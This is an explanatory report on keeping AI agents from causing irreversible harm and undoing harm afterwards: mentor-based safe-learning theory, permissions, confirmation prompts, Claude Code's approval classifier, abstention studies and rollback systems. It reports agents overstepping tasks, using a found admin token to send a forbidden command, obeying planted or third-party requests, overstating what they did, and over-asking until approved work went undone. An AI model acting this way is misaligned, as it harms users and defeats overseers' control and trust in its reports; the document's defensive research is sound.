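Step 4 compares a proposed action only with precedents for the same kind of action. If the shop's agent proposes to delete a database, it needs a close precedent for a deletion, and precedents for reading files don't help, however many there are.

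Hedge limits how often the agent departs from the mentor, and the familiarity test limits how much risk each departure can add. In a run of 1 million rounds where one number describes each situation, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks about 100,000 times and departs from the mentor about 100 times. Each departure adds a risk of at most about 1 in 10,000, so together they add at most about 1%. For a run of 100 million rounds, the agent would use a stricter familiarity test. The total added risk would fall to about 0.2%, and the agent would ask in about 5% of rounds instead of 10%.

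Safe learning here depends heavily on local generalisation. Without it, one departure could be fatal however familiar the situation, so the agent would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even for learnable classes.

### When actions have lasting consequences

The 2024 model scores the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it doesn't penalize an agent for getting into a hopeless position. It also gives no credit for finishing a task, so it measures only safety.

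*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), removes both restrictions. The agent's actions determine what it faces next, nothing resets it, and it cannot get back from some states. Regret compares a run by the mentor with a separate run by the agent from the same starting point. If the mentor's first action leads somewhere good and the agent's leads into a trap, the agent's regret is almost as large as T.

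An agent much like the earlier one can still achieve sublinear regret while asking for help in a vanishing share of rounds. The proof splits the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. The agent never sees its payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and the safety guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. The proof uses definitions based on the probabilities of moving between states to limit how far the agent's states can stray from the mentor's.

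The resulting regret is at most about T times the added risk in the safety model. The factor of T appears because one mistake can ruin every remaining step. Such mistakes void DAgger's guarantee, but the guarantee here still holds because the total added risk shrinks as T grows.

### Other ways to decide when to ask

Kosoy's earlier algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. The agent consults the advisor whenever a still-plausible hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the action the agent is considering. The advisor only has to avoid traps and occasionally take the best action, so the agent can eventually outperform the advisor. But the method needs a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions, and a coding agent rarely encounters exactly the same state twice.

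Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make the agent pessimistic. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. When something happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out that −L will follow forever. If it gives that outcome probability p, the value it expects is at most

1 − (L + 1) × p.

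The agent hands control to a mentor when this value falls to −1 or below. With L at 1,000, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough to trigger the handover. If L is large enough, the agent's reward-seeking part will not cause an event that has a short description until a mentor has caused it. The mentors don't have to recognise every dangerous action, as long as their own actions are safe.

Each additional bit in an event's description doubles the L that the guarantee requires. "Deleting the live database" probably has a long description, because it depends on which of the shop's databases is live, so protecting against it would require a very large L, which would make the agent defer more often. Ebtekar and Cohen add that nobody can compute their agent exactly, that it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be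 unable to stop.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, drop the mentor because it may be impractical to give every deployed system a human supervisor. Their agent can either follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, or abstain and earn 0. It acts only in situations fairly close to the one where the policy is known to work, and stops acting in any part of that region where the results turn out badly. When the inputs vary widely enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every input is far from the familiar one, no agent can learn safely, so it should always abstain.

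Abstaining is a natural choice for a program that screens X-rays, because a doctor can look at the image instead. For the shop's agent, it depends on when the agent stops. Stopping before it has moved any data delays the work by an afternoon, but stopping halfway could leave some new orders in one database and some in the other.

### A mentor who is available and right

These guarantees mostly compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per round, it has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, and an agent that does equally well has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses for which no such mentor exists.

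An agent that asks for help in 10% of a million rounds needs 100,000 careful answers from its mentor. People who approve actions in bulk tend to stop reading them, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned, and the model doesn't account for mentor fatigue.

The mentor in the model also says what she would do in the situation without first seeing the agent's proposal, which is harder than approving it. If the shop's engineer had to name the database to delete, she would probably look it up, and the difference between her answer and the agent's would expose the mistake. If she only had to approve deleting the "old" database, she could easily say yes.

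### Measuring what is familiar

Robots that ask for help in unfamiliar states estimate how unfamiliar a state is from disagreement among copies of the policy. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows the exact distance between situations, which is a much stronger requirement. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built, and say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

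The distance between two situations has to reflect how much their danger differs. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place the two spots far apart. The same is true of the shop's databases. Their names differ by a few characters and the commands to delete them look almost the same, but deleting one is routine and deleting the other could close the business. If the measure used only the text of the command, the agent would treat the routine deletion as a close precedent and go ahead with the dangerous one. Including the number of orders received in the past hour would prevent this. The agent doesn't have to build the measure itself, but somebody has to know which facts it should include.

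The agent also asks more questions when each situation takes more numbers to describe, because it needs precedents for many more combinations. By the 2025 bounds, again without constants, an agent in a run of a million rounds asks questions in about 3% of rounds if one number describes each situation, 10% with two numbers, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. With ten numbers, it would take 10^33 rounds to get the share down to 3%. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would reduce this considerably. Language-model agents do start with a great deal of knowledge, which gives some reason to hope they will do better than the worst case, but no theorem here covers them.

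### Harm that nobody can see yet

Delay doesn't slow this kind of learning as it slows the observe-and-patch loop, because the agent doesn't learn from harm. But the mentor has to recognise the danger before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the agent asks whether to delete an archive that the accountants open once a quarter. If the engineer mentoring it doesn't know they use the archive, she may say yes, and the agent will then treat similar archives as safe to delete.

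The model also assumes that the agent can see its whole state. The shop's agent saw two names but not which one was live. Matching a name to a configuration file is routine, so a test of familiarity would probably not have made it ask at step 2. By step 42, the agent would have described its situation as deleting a test copy, which is also routine. To catch the error, the test would need facts about the database that don't depend on what the agent believes.

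People often learn caution from milder harm. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who gets serious but not fatal food poisoning and is more careful afterwards, but they note that their model leaves this out. Liaw and Plaut's agent does learn this way, but only where no single loss is too large. Christiano's low-stakes setting assumes this condition holds throughout the deployment. Where a single loss could be too large, the agent depends on what somebody else already knows.

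## What can stop a destructive action before it runs?

The people who set up an agent can build some of what they know into the system around it, so that a dangerous command fails, waits, or goes to someone who can judge it. Most of these safeguards are older than AI agents, because employees and ordinary scripts also delete the wrong thing. Each checks something different, so each misses different mistakes.

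| Safeguard | What it checks | What it costs | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Whether this login may do this operation | Working out what each job needs; jobs that stall | Wrong actions that the job's own permissions allow |
| Separate test and live systems | Which system the agent can reach | A second system to maintain | Mistakes in work that has to happen on the live system |
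| Confirmation for named actions | The action, as the approver sees it | The approver's attention | Actions missing from the list; prompts that nobody reads |
| Delayed deletion | Nothing; it postpones every deletion | Storage, and data kept too long | Overwritten data, emails, payments; losses noticed after the delay |
| Spending and rate limits | A running total of money, calls or records | Large legitimate jobs that stop halfway | One small, irreplaceable loss |
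| Dry run | The list of things a command would change | Time, and a tool that supports it | A list of the right length with the wrong item on it |
| An agent that asks | Whether information or approval is missing | Interrupted and unfinished work | Mistakes that the agent does not doubt |

### A rule or a missing permission

If the shop's engineer had written "never delete the live database" in the agent's instructions, the agent could still have deleted it and lost the orders, because it mistook that database for the test copy. A login with no right to delete databases would have stopped the command despite this mistake. That restriction would also hold if a malicious web page overrode the agent's instructions, because the page can't add permissions to a login.

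Instructions change what agents do. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless tasks that gave them opportunities to do more than the user had asked. One task was to tidy a folder that held two junk files and the only copy of some live login details. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it could touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios when the researchers removed only that statement. However, users rarely write such a statement, and it covers only what they think of.

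The rate of overstepping also depended on the harness. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% and was lowest in OpenHands, which stops to ask whether to continue. A later benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found an average rate of 19.51% across 20 combinations of agent and model. It generates scenarios designed to provoke overstepping, so the rate should be lower in ordinary use.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared written rules with a gate, a filter in front of a mock service that blocked forbidden requests. Three coding agents worked with temptations within reach, such as a powerful credential and a destructive command on the service. They attempted forbidden actions in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without a rules file and 2 with one, and the gate blocked all 5. In one attempt, an agent with the rules file sent the destructive command using an administrator's token from a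 backup file, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it had found.

Five attempts are too few to show whether the rules made attempts less common. An error in Dhuri's script also meant that agents given the rules were never tested on the service without the gate.

However, the file also lowered the score of OpenAI's Codex on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, because two of its rules conflicted on the set tasks and Codex followed the one that led it to add features nobody had asked for. A gate that blocks only forbidden requests should have little effect on the rest of the work.

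Permissions become a weaker safeguard when people widen them. A missing permission also stops legitimate jobs, and the quickest fix is to grant more than the job needs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about 43% of active users of the terminal version had a rule that lets the agent run any program in a language such as Python without asking. A Python program can run any other command, so in practice this rule allows everything.

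### Harm outside the task

Permissions matter most when something in the environment draws the agent away from its task. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 tasks in AppWorld, the simulated phone apps, and ran 16 models on them. Each task had a plain version and versions with up to four hazards:

- somebody other than the user asks for a change to the task
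- text planted in a record asks for an unrelated action
- a record asks the agent to change something in an app that the task does not involve
- a change returns an error that leaves it unclear whether the change went through.

Averaged over the models, agents caused an irreversible effect outside the task in 1.5% of runs in the plain versions and 20.0% with all the hazards present. The increase came mainly from the request to use another app, which produced a rate of 25.2% by itself, while the other three hazards produced between 1.9% and 5.9% each.

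The agents could make changes in every app, and only the user's request indicated which apps the task covered. A login limited to those apps would have blocked most of the stray changes.

It would not have helped with requests from other people. In one task, the user chose a new password, and a friend then emailed to suggest a different one. The agents obeyed such messages in 46.2% of the runs in which they read them. An agent that obeys enters the wrong value in an app it is supposed to use and has permission to use. A confirmation that shows the user the new password could catch this.

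The 20.0% rate shows how readily agents treat a passing request as part of the job, though users shouldn't expect that rate themselves, because Lia and Dipta planted the hazards. The share of runs in which the agent claimed more than it had done also rose, from 27.4% to 61.4%, so users would often not learn of the failure from the agent.

### Making the action wait

Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour wait, does not depend on anyone's judgement at the moment of the command. It works best if the system takes the data out of use at once and erases it later, so that anything relying on the data stops working while somebody can still cancel the deletion. Otherwise, the mistake may go unnoticed until the data is gone.

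The right length for a deletion delay depends on how soon somebody would notice the loss. The shop's staff would notice missing orders within minutes. But if the accountants open their archive once every 90 days and the agent deletes it at a random moment, a 48-hour delay gives them about a 2% chance of noticing in time, and a 30-day delay gives them a one in three chance. Longer delays take more storage and keep data that customers may have asked the shop to erase. They also don't free any space until they end, which is a problem when an agent is deleting files to make room, as the one that destroyed weeks of computation was.

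A dry run prints what a command would change without changing anything, and would have exposed the script that deleted 48,218 live files. The harness can automate this check by asking the agent how many files it expects to delete and cancelling the command if the dry run lists more. The check would not have helped at the shop, where the dry run would have listed one database, as the agent expected.

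Rate and spending limits also work by counting, with no need to interpret the action. A limit of 8,000 deleted files per job would have stopped that script early in the live project. It would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to a single command.

### Asking a person first

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and had Claude classify them. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73% figure is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

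Even if few calls are irreversible, a large share of runs can contain one. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of runs with 100 calls would contain at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true share should be lower, but Anthropic could not measure it because it could not link its customers' calls into runs.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches in which the agent works on its own), compared with 5% for new users.

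Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each action to watching the agent, but notes that they may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Either way, the figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and people do not watch continuously. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and warned that users who are supposed to watch may become complacent or distracted.

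Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which is not necessarily careless, since most of the commands are safe. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

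The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with a classifier. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were the same at the first prompt and the fiftieth.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is a single decision about something the user cares about, while permission prompts come by the dozen and mostly concern harmless commands. This suggests developers should require confirmation only for a few named kinds of action. If the shop's engineer saw a prompt only when the agent was about to delete a database or send money, she would see few prompts and have a reason to read each one.

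The wording of the approval request also matters. If the agent has mistaken an active database for an old one, "Delete the database that took 214 orders in the past hour?" shows the engineer evidence of the mistake, while "Delete the old database?" only repeats it.

### A classifier as the approver

Anthropic made automatic approval the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started that way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions are checked. Reading and searching files needs no check. Edits inside the project folder don't need one either, because developers can review them through version control. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow them based on the user's messages and the agent's tool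 calls. The harness withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that a persuasive but mistaken justification can't influence the decision.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed about nine of them (17%), but with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. A blocked agent usually looks for another way to do the job, and the harness prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

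In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user said for consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change is not permission to overwrite its history. The shop's engineer asked the agent to move to a smaller database, which the classifier could easily have mistaken for consent to delete the old one. The harness also withholds the output of the agent's tools from the classifier, in case it contains malicious instructions. At the shop, that output would have held most of the evidence about which database was live.

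The classifier still did much better than the paid testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had rejected only 6 of the 116 it let through, so an inattentive person approving commands after the classifier would have added very little. A careful one may add much more, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Stopping when something is missing

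The agent can also decline to act. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents seldom do this because developers reward them for finishing. Some tests of web agents give zero points both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks the user's credit card number. Under such scoring, guessing a missing detail can raise an agent's score but never lower it.

One proposal is "informed abstention", in which the harness blocks the next call, names what is missing and moves to a specific way of getting it. The operation's requirements, rather than the agent's confidence, determine when this happens.

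- A required input is missing. The user asks for a bonus for Sarah, but two employees have that name, so the agent asks which one.
- The agent can't confirm the state of the system, such as whether a server has restarted. It makes one limited check, then hands over to a person if the answer is still unclear.
- Nobody has approved this particular commitment. The agent says exactly what it is about to do and asks for approval.

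Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this in 144 simulated scenarios from personnel work and server administration. In 120 of them the agent should have stopped, and in the other 24 it had everything it needed, including approval. They ran seven models with no rule, with a cautious rule in the prompt, and with checks in the harness. Each cell below gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped, followed by the share of approved tasks it finished.

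| Model | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Checks in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With the rule in its prompt, GPT-4o finished one of 24 approved tasks because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The same rule made Gemini 2.5 Pro finish more tasks, so a developer can't predict the effect of a cautious instruction without testing it. With the checks in the harness, abstention left each model with between 2 and 6 of the 24 approved tasks unfinished.

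The harness may not account for all of the improvement. In that setup, the prompt also told the agents not to ask again once the user had confirmed, and asking again was what had ruined the prompt-only results. The set of approved tasks is also so small that one task changes the score by four points.

Anthropic found that, in real use, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. Asking helps when the agent or the harness can tell something is missing. The shop's agent had a name for every field, so only a check of the database would have caught the mistake.

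### Judging in advance whether an action can be undone

Confirmation prompts are easier to limit if the system can identify irreversible actions. A command's name is a poor guide because the same deletion may be harmless in one place and permanent in another. Claude Code lets the agent edit project files without a check, but version control can restore only committed work. Anthropic therefore now gives the classifier the repository's current status before any Git command that could discard uncommitted work.

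The same idea would work for other deletions. Before an agent deletes a database, the harness could check whether another copy exists, whether that copy is out of the command's reach, and how old it is. At PocketOS, the ordinary backups would have failed the second check, and Crane's three-month-old copy would have failed the third.

Researchers have also tried to have agents learn from experience which actions are reversible. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two moments from the same run came first. The order is clear if an egg is whole in one and broken in the other, but not if a door is open in one and closed in the other. When the model predicts the order with high confidence, the actions in between are probably irreversible. The agent can avoid such actions while it explores, or a filter can reject them before they run.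 In simple simulated tasks, the filter eliminated failures and side effects without any reward signal.

This is hard to apply to the shop. The model needs many examples of irreversible events before it can recognise them, which is acceptable in a simulation but not on a live database. The order of events is also an imperfect sign of irreversibility. An online purchase always goes from unpaid to paid, but the shop can refund it. A model trained without examples of refunds would classify the payment as irreversible.

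A language model can recognize that payments and deletions are risky, so it shouldn't need to learn this by trial, but it is less clear whether it acts accordingly. Lia and Dipta found that agents followed instructions from people with no authority over the task about as often when the instructions involved money or credentials as when the change was reversible.

### When every step is harmless

All these safeguards get weaker when the harm comes from many small actions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite work by Xie and colleagues (2025) showing that individually safe tool calls can cause harm in sequence. Suppose the shop asks its agent to merge duplicate customer records. The agent assumes that customers with the same name are the same person, and merges 4,000 pairs, one at a time.

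Narrow credentials can't stop a wrong merge, because the agent's login has to allow merges. An approval prompt for each merge would show two records with the same name, which look like duplicates, and few people would still be reading the prompts by the fiftieth. Abstention doesn't help, because every merge has all its inputs and the user approved the job. Delaying deletion protects the records that the agent removes but not the ones it overwrites, and the affected customers might take weeks to complain. The classifier receives the agent's earlier calls, so it could in principle detect a pattern, but Anthropic measured its accuracy on single actions.

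Limits on the size of each action have the same gap. If the harness requires approval only when one command changes more than 20 records, an agent that takes 500 steps can change 10,000 records without needing approval. A limit on the total closes this gap. The harness could pause after the first 50 merges and show the engineer ten of them, picked at random, with addresses and purchase histories. If a third of the merges are wrong, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten is wrong. A dry run of the whole job could reveal a problem before any records are merged, by listing 4,000 merges when the shop expected perhaps 300.

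Both remedies work less well when errors are rare. If only 1% of the merges are wrong, 40 customers lose part of their history, and a sample of ten merges has less than a 10% chance of including a wrong one. The total also has to be kept per login rather than per run, or it resets to zero each time somebody gives the agent another batch.

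## How much of an agent's damage can be undone?

Some wrong actions will get past every safeguard, and what people can do afterwards depends on the kind of effect. Suppose the online shop's manager asks an agent to record a new discount for a wholesale customer, book her a flight to visit them, and email them the contract. The shop has two wholesale customers with nearly the same name, and the agent confuses them. It changes the wrong customer's discount in the shop's database, books a flight to the wrong city, and emails the wrong customer a contract meant for a competitor. The manager can restore the old discount and cancel the flight, perhaps for a fee, but she can't take back the competitor's prices once the customer has seen them.

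### Restorable, compensable and final effects

The trip has one effect of each kind.

- A restorable effect is one that somebody can reverse exactly, such as an edit to a file under version control, or to a database entry whose old value is in a backup.
- A compensable effect stays on the record, but a new action can offset it. A refund offsets a payment, although the seller may keep a fee and the bank statement will show both.
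- A final effect is one that nobody can reverse or offset, such as a disclosed secret or an email that the recipient has read and acted on.

Whether damage is restorable, compensable or final depends on the circumstances. At PocketOS, the deletion was restorable only because Railway had a second set of backups. An email is restorable while it waits in the outbox. A leaked password is compensable if an engineer replaces it before anybody uses it, but a leaked contract is final.

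### Checkpoints, transactions and sagas

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. Restoring it undoes all later changes to whatever the copy covers, including good work, but leaves changes to anything else in place.

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all. The program can roll the changes back until it commits the transaction, which makes them permanent, and other users normally don't see them before then. If the agent had changed the discount in an open transaction, the manager could have undone the change completely. But a database often locks the entries that an open transaction has changed, so other programs that need to change them must wait. A wait of a second is fine, but an agent may work for hours. The shop's transaction also doesn't cover the airline's bookings, which are in another company's database.

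The computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem tackled the problem of long jobs in *Sagas* (1987). They split a job into short transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which commits at once. For each one, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction, C, that undoes its meaning. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order. It therefore carries out one of two sequences:

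T1, T2, …, Tn

or

T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1.

If the system changed the discount and booked the flight but the email failed, it would cancel the flight and then put the discount back. Compensation doesn't restore everything exactly as it was. Cancelling the manager's seat frees it, but passengers who booked in the meantime keep theirs. Other programs can also act on a step before the system compensates for it, and a saga doesn't notify them.

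Developers now use sagas for jobs that involve several companies' services. It is best to put a step that cannot be undone or compensated for last. If the agent had sent the email only after someone had checked the booking and the discount, the manager might have noticed the wrong city in time.

Agents fit this scheme badly in two ways. First, the programmer of a saga knows the steps in advance, but an agent chooses them as it goes. Developers can get around this by pairing each tool with one that undoes it, so that the booking tool comes with a cancelling tool and the harness records the booking number. That doesn't work for a general tool such as the terminal, where the agent can run any command. Second, a saga starts compensating when a step fails. In the manager's case every step succeeded, so nothing would trigger the compensations until a person noticed the mistake.

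### Doing the same thing twice

Suppose an agent asks an airline for a seat and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The airline may or may not have made the booking. Ordinary software handles this by resending the identical request with the same idempotency key, a label that lets the airline recognise the repeat and return any booking it already made.

When an agent retries a booking, its language model writes the request afresh, and might choose a flight ten minutes later or spell out the manager's middle name. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that a key computed from the first request may then fail to match the second, and the airline sells two seats. The harness can avoid this by creating the key from the purpose, such as "outbound flight for this visit", before the first attempt. The agent should also check for an existing booking before it tries again.

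Two tests that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite suggest that duplicates are common. In LIMBO, leading models duplicated a request that was still in progress or had arrived twice in 56–74% of episodes. Attaching a key to every request that made a change cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, though these figures must come from a different mix of cases. In UndoBench, agents that simply retried when the confirmation was lost duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials.

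Restoring an agent to a checkpoint creates the same danger. If the agent pays a deposit and is then restored to a point before the payment, the payment still stands but the agent has no record of it, so it may pay again. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite work showing that this can happen with current tools for restoring agents, and add that these tools often don't record which outside effects have already taken place.

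### Rewinding the agent and its files

Restoring an earlier state can work very well for an agent's own files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the agent's context and a snapshot of its working folder before every query to the model. One tool lets the agent list earlier checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each, and another lets it return to the one it chooses. To go back, the agent must write a note about what went wrong and what to try instead. The system then restores the files and context, and adds this note and any from earlier rewinds to the context.

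When the system rewinds to a checkpoint, it reads the results of earlier steps from a log instead of running them again. If the agent had booked a flight before the checkpoint, the system would not book it twice. Everything after the checkpoint runs live.

The main test was MettleBench, 82 engineering tasks that the same team built from existing ones. Each task has 5 to 12 hidden requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program shows it the first unmet requirement, and the run ends after five submissions in a row fail on the same one. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

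| After a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Carry on, while a second model blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Rewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With the smaller model, the lead over starting again is within what chance could produce.

The gain comes from undoing damage without losing finished work, as one task shows. The agent had to repair software for reading astronomical images and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. An agent that carried on made new damaged files that did not match the originals. An agent that started again got the originals back but lost its finished repairs each time, and failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent returned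 to the moment before it ran the program, kept the repairs and met every requirement.

MettleBench suits the method because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo, and the agent learns quickly that something is wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which another team built, the agent solved 74 of 89 tasks when it rewound, 70 when it carried on and 63 when it started again. The four-task lead is only weak evidence that rewinding works better than carrying on.

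Zhuang and colleagues also tested the system with GPT-5.4, switching off one part at a time. Without the notes, the agent solved 51.2% of the tasks. When the system restored the files but not the context, the agent solved 65.9%. When it restored the context but not the files, the agent solved only 43.9%, compared with 62.2% when it carried on without any rewinding. This is probably because the restored context describes the files as they were before later changes that are still in place.

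This last result matters for effects outside the working folder, which AgentRewind doesn't reverse, including those of network requests, calls to other companies' services and programs running elsewhere. After a rewind, the agent's record of the airline is as out of date as its record of the files was in that test. One stray booking should do less harm than a whole folder in the wrong state, but the agent has no more reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

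### What the agent keeps after a rollback

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) deals with what the agent should remember. Its agent can request a rollback but can't carry one out. A separate call to the same model reviews the run whenever the agent asks, and otherwise every four to eight steps, or sooner if the run looks doubtful. If that call approves a rollback, the model picks out the stretch of the run where the mistake probably happened, then chooses the latest checkpoint in that stretch that avoids the problem, to keep as much good work as possible.

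The rollback restores the environment and the agent's context, but a separate memory survives. It holds the goal, facts about the environment (including what the agent has ruled out), milestones that earlier attempts reached, and the reason the latest attempt failed. It omits the agent's current situation because the rollback changes it. For example, "a soap bottle was on the counter" may still be useful after a rollback, but "I am holding the soap bottle" is no longer true.

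Yu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and GAIA (questions that need web searches and files). They compared its average success rate across the three with the best competing method's.

| Model | Best competing method | Rollback with memory | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 43.91% | 47.00% | 3.09 |
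| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.86% | 69.43% | 6.57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.50% | 76.54% | 3.04 |

The method came first in eight of the nine pairings of model and test. In the ninth, Qwen3.8-27B on GAIA, it lost by about two points to a method that starts again with written lessons. With DeepSeek-V3, the best competitor was a plain agent with no recovery method, so the other ways of correcting the agent made it worse on average.

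Memory and rollback work much better together than separately. On ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, the plain agent succeeded in 67.9% of tasks. Memory alone raised this to 70.5% and rollback alone to 69.4%, but using both raised it to 76.8%. AgentRewind's agent also did badly without its notes, probably because it repeated its mistakes.

This method can't undo outside effects either. Yu and colleagues note that restoring a checkpoint can't retract an email. In the two simulations, if they had no saved copy of a checkpoint, they reset the environment and replayed the actions up to that point. This is harmless in a game, but on live services it would send every earlier email and payment again.

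### A belief that survives

A computer can check whether a stored item has changed since it was saved. This check doesn't catch a mistaken belief that was already wrong when the agent saved it. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a test in which tools returned faulty results. Agents flagged explicit errors in 91% of trials, but wrong values that looked plausible in only 59%.

In one failure that Yu and colleagues describe, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel first, and since it could hold only one thing, every attempt to take the cloth failed with the message "Nothing happens." The model then wrote into the memory that the cloth was impossible to pick up. The fourth rollback finally returned the agent to the start with its hand empty, so it could have taken the cloth. But the memory still contained advice against taking it, and the agent picked up the towel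 again. It ran out of steps after nine rollbacks.

Rollback had removed the obstacle but left the wrong explanation of it in the agent's memory. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. They propose storing each fact with its source, when it was observed and the conclusions drawn from it. If the fact turns out to be wrong, the system can then discard those conclusions too. In the cloth example, the memory would have recorded that the attempts failed while the agent was holding a towel.

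### The flight, the email and the discount

Suppose the manager finds the mistake an hour after the agent finishes. The mechanisms reach different parts of the damage.

| Mechanism | Discount in the shop's database | Flight | Emailed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind, or rollback with memory | Not reached, unless the database is a file in the agent's folder | Not reached | Not reached |
| Database transaction | Reached only until the agent commits it | Not reached | Not reached |
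| Database backup | Reached while a copy from before the change exists | Not reached | Not reached |
| Saga | Reached if the harness recorded the old value | Cancelled, perhaps for a fee | Not reached; the shop can only ask the customer to delete it |

If the manager rewinds the agent to the point before it confused the two customers and lets it try again, it may well choose the right customer. It would then book a second flight without cancelling the first, because its restored context contains no booking. The memory that Yu and colleagues designed might not prevent this. The instructions for writing it require past achievements to be recorded as history, never as the present state, on the grounds that the rollback has undone them. That is right in a simulation, but a real airline would still hold the first booking.

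It is safer to compensate for the agent's outside actions before returning it to the checkpoint. The harness lists those actions from its own log, which doesn't depend on the agent's memory. Someone cancels the flight, restores the discount and warns the competitor that its contract has leaked. The agent then returns to the checkpoint with a note of the effects that remain, such as the cancellation fee and the email. Someone also has to tell the agent which customer is which, so that it doesn't email the wrong one again.

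### What delay takes away

A longer delay D increases the sum of expected harm because more harmful events occur before the fix. It also makes each event harder to undo, because an effect that was reversible at first may become compensable or final.

If an agent books a flight by mistake, the shop may be able to cancel it for free within 24 hours, depending on the fare, and for a fee after that. Once the plane has left, the shop has probably lost the whole fare.

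The damage from the discount grows as other people and programs rely on it. The billing program uses it for every invoice, the customer plans its purchases around the lower price, and the accountants include the invoices in the quarterly report. Restoring the old value after a month corrects only future invoices. The shop still has to reissue the earlier ones, correct the report and ask the customer to pay the difference, which it may refuse.

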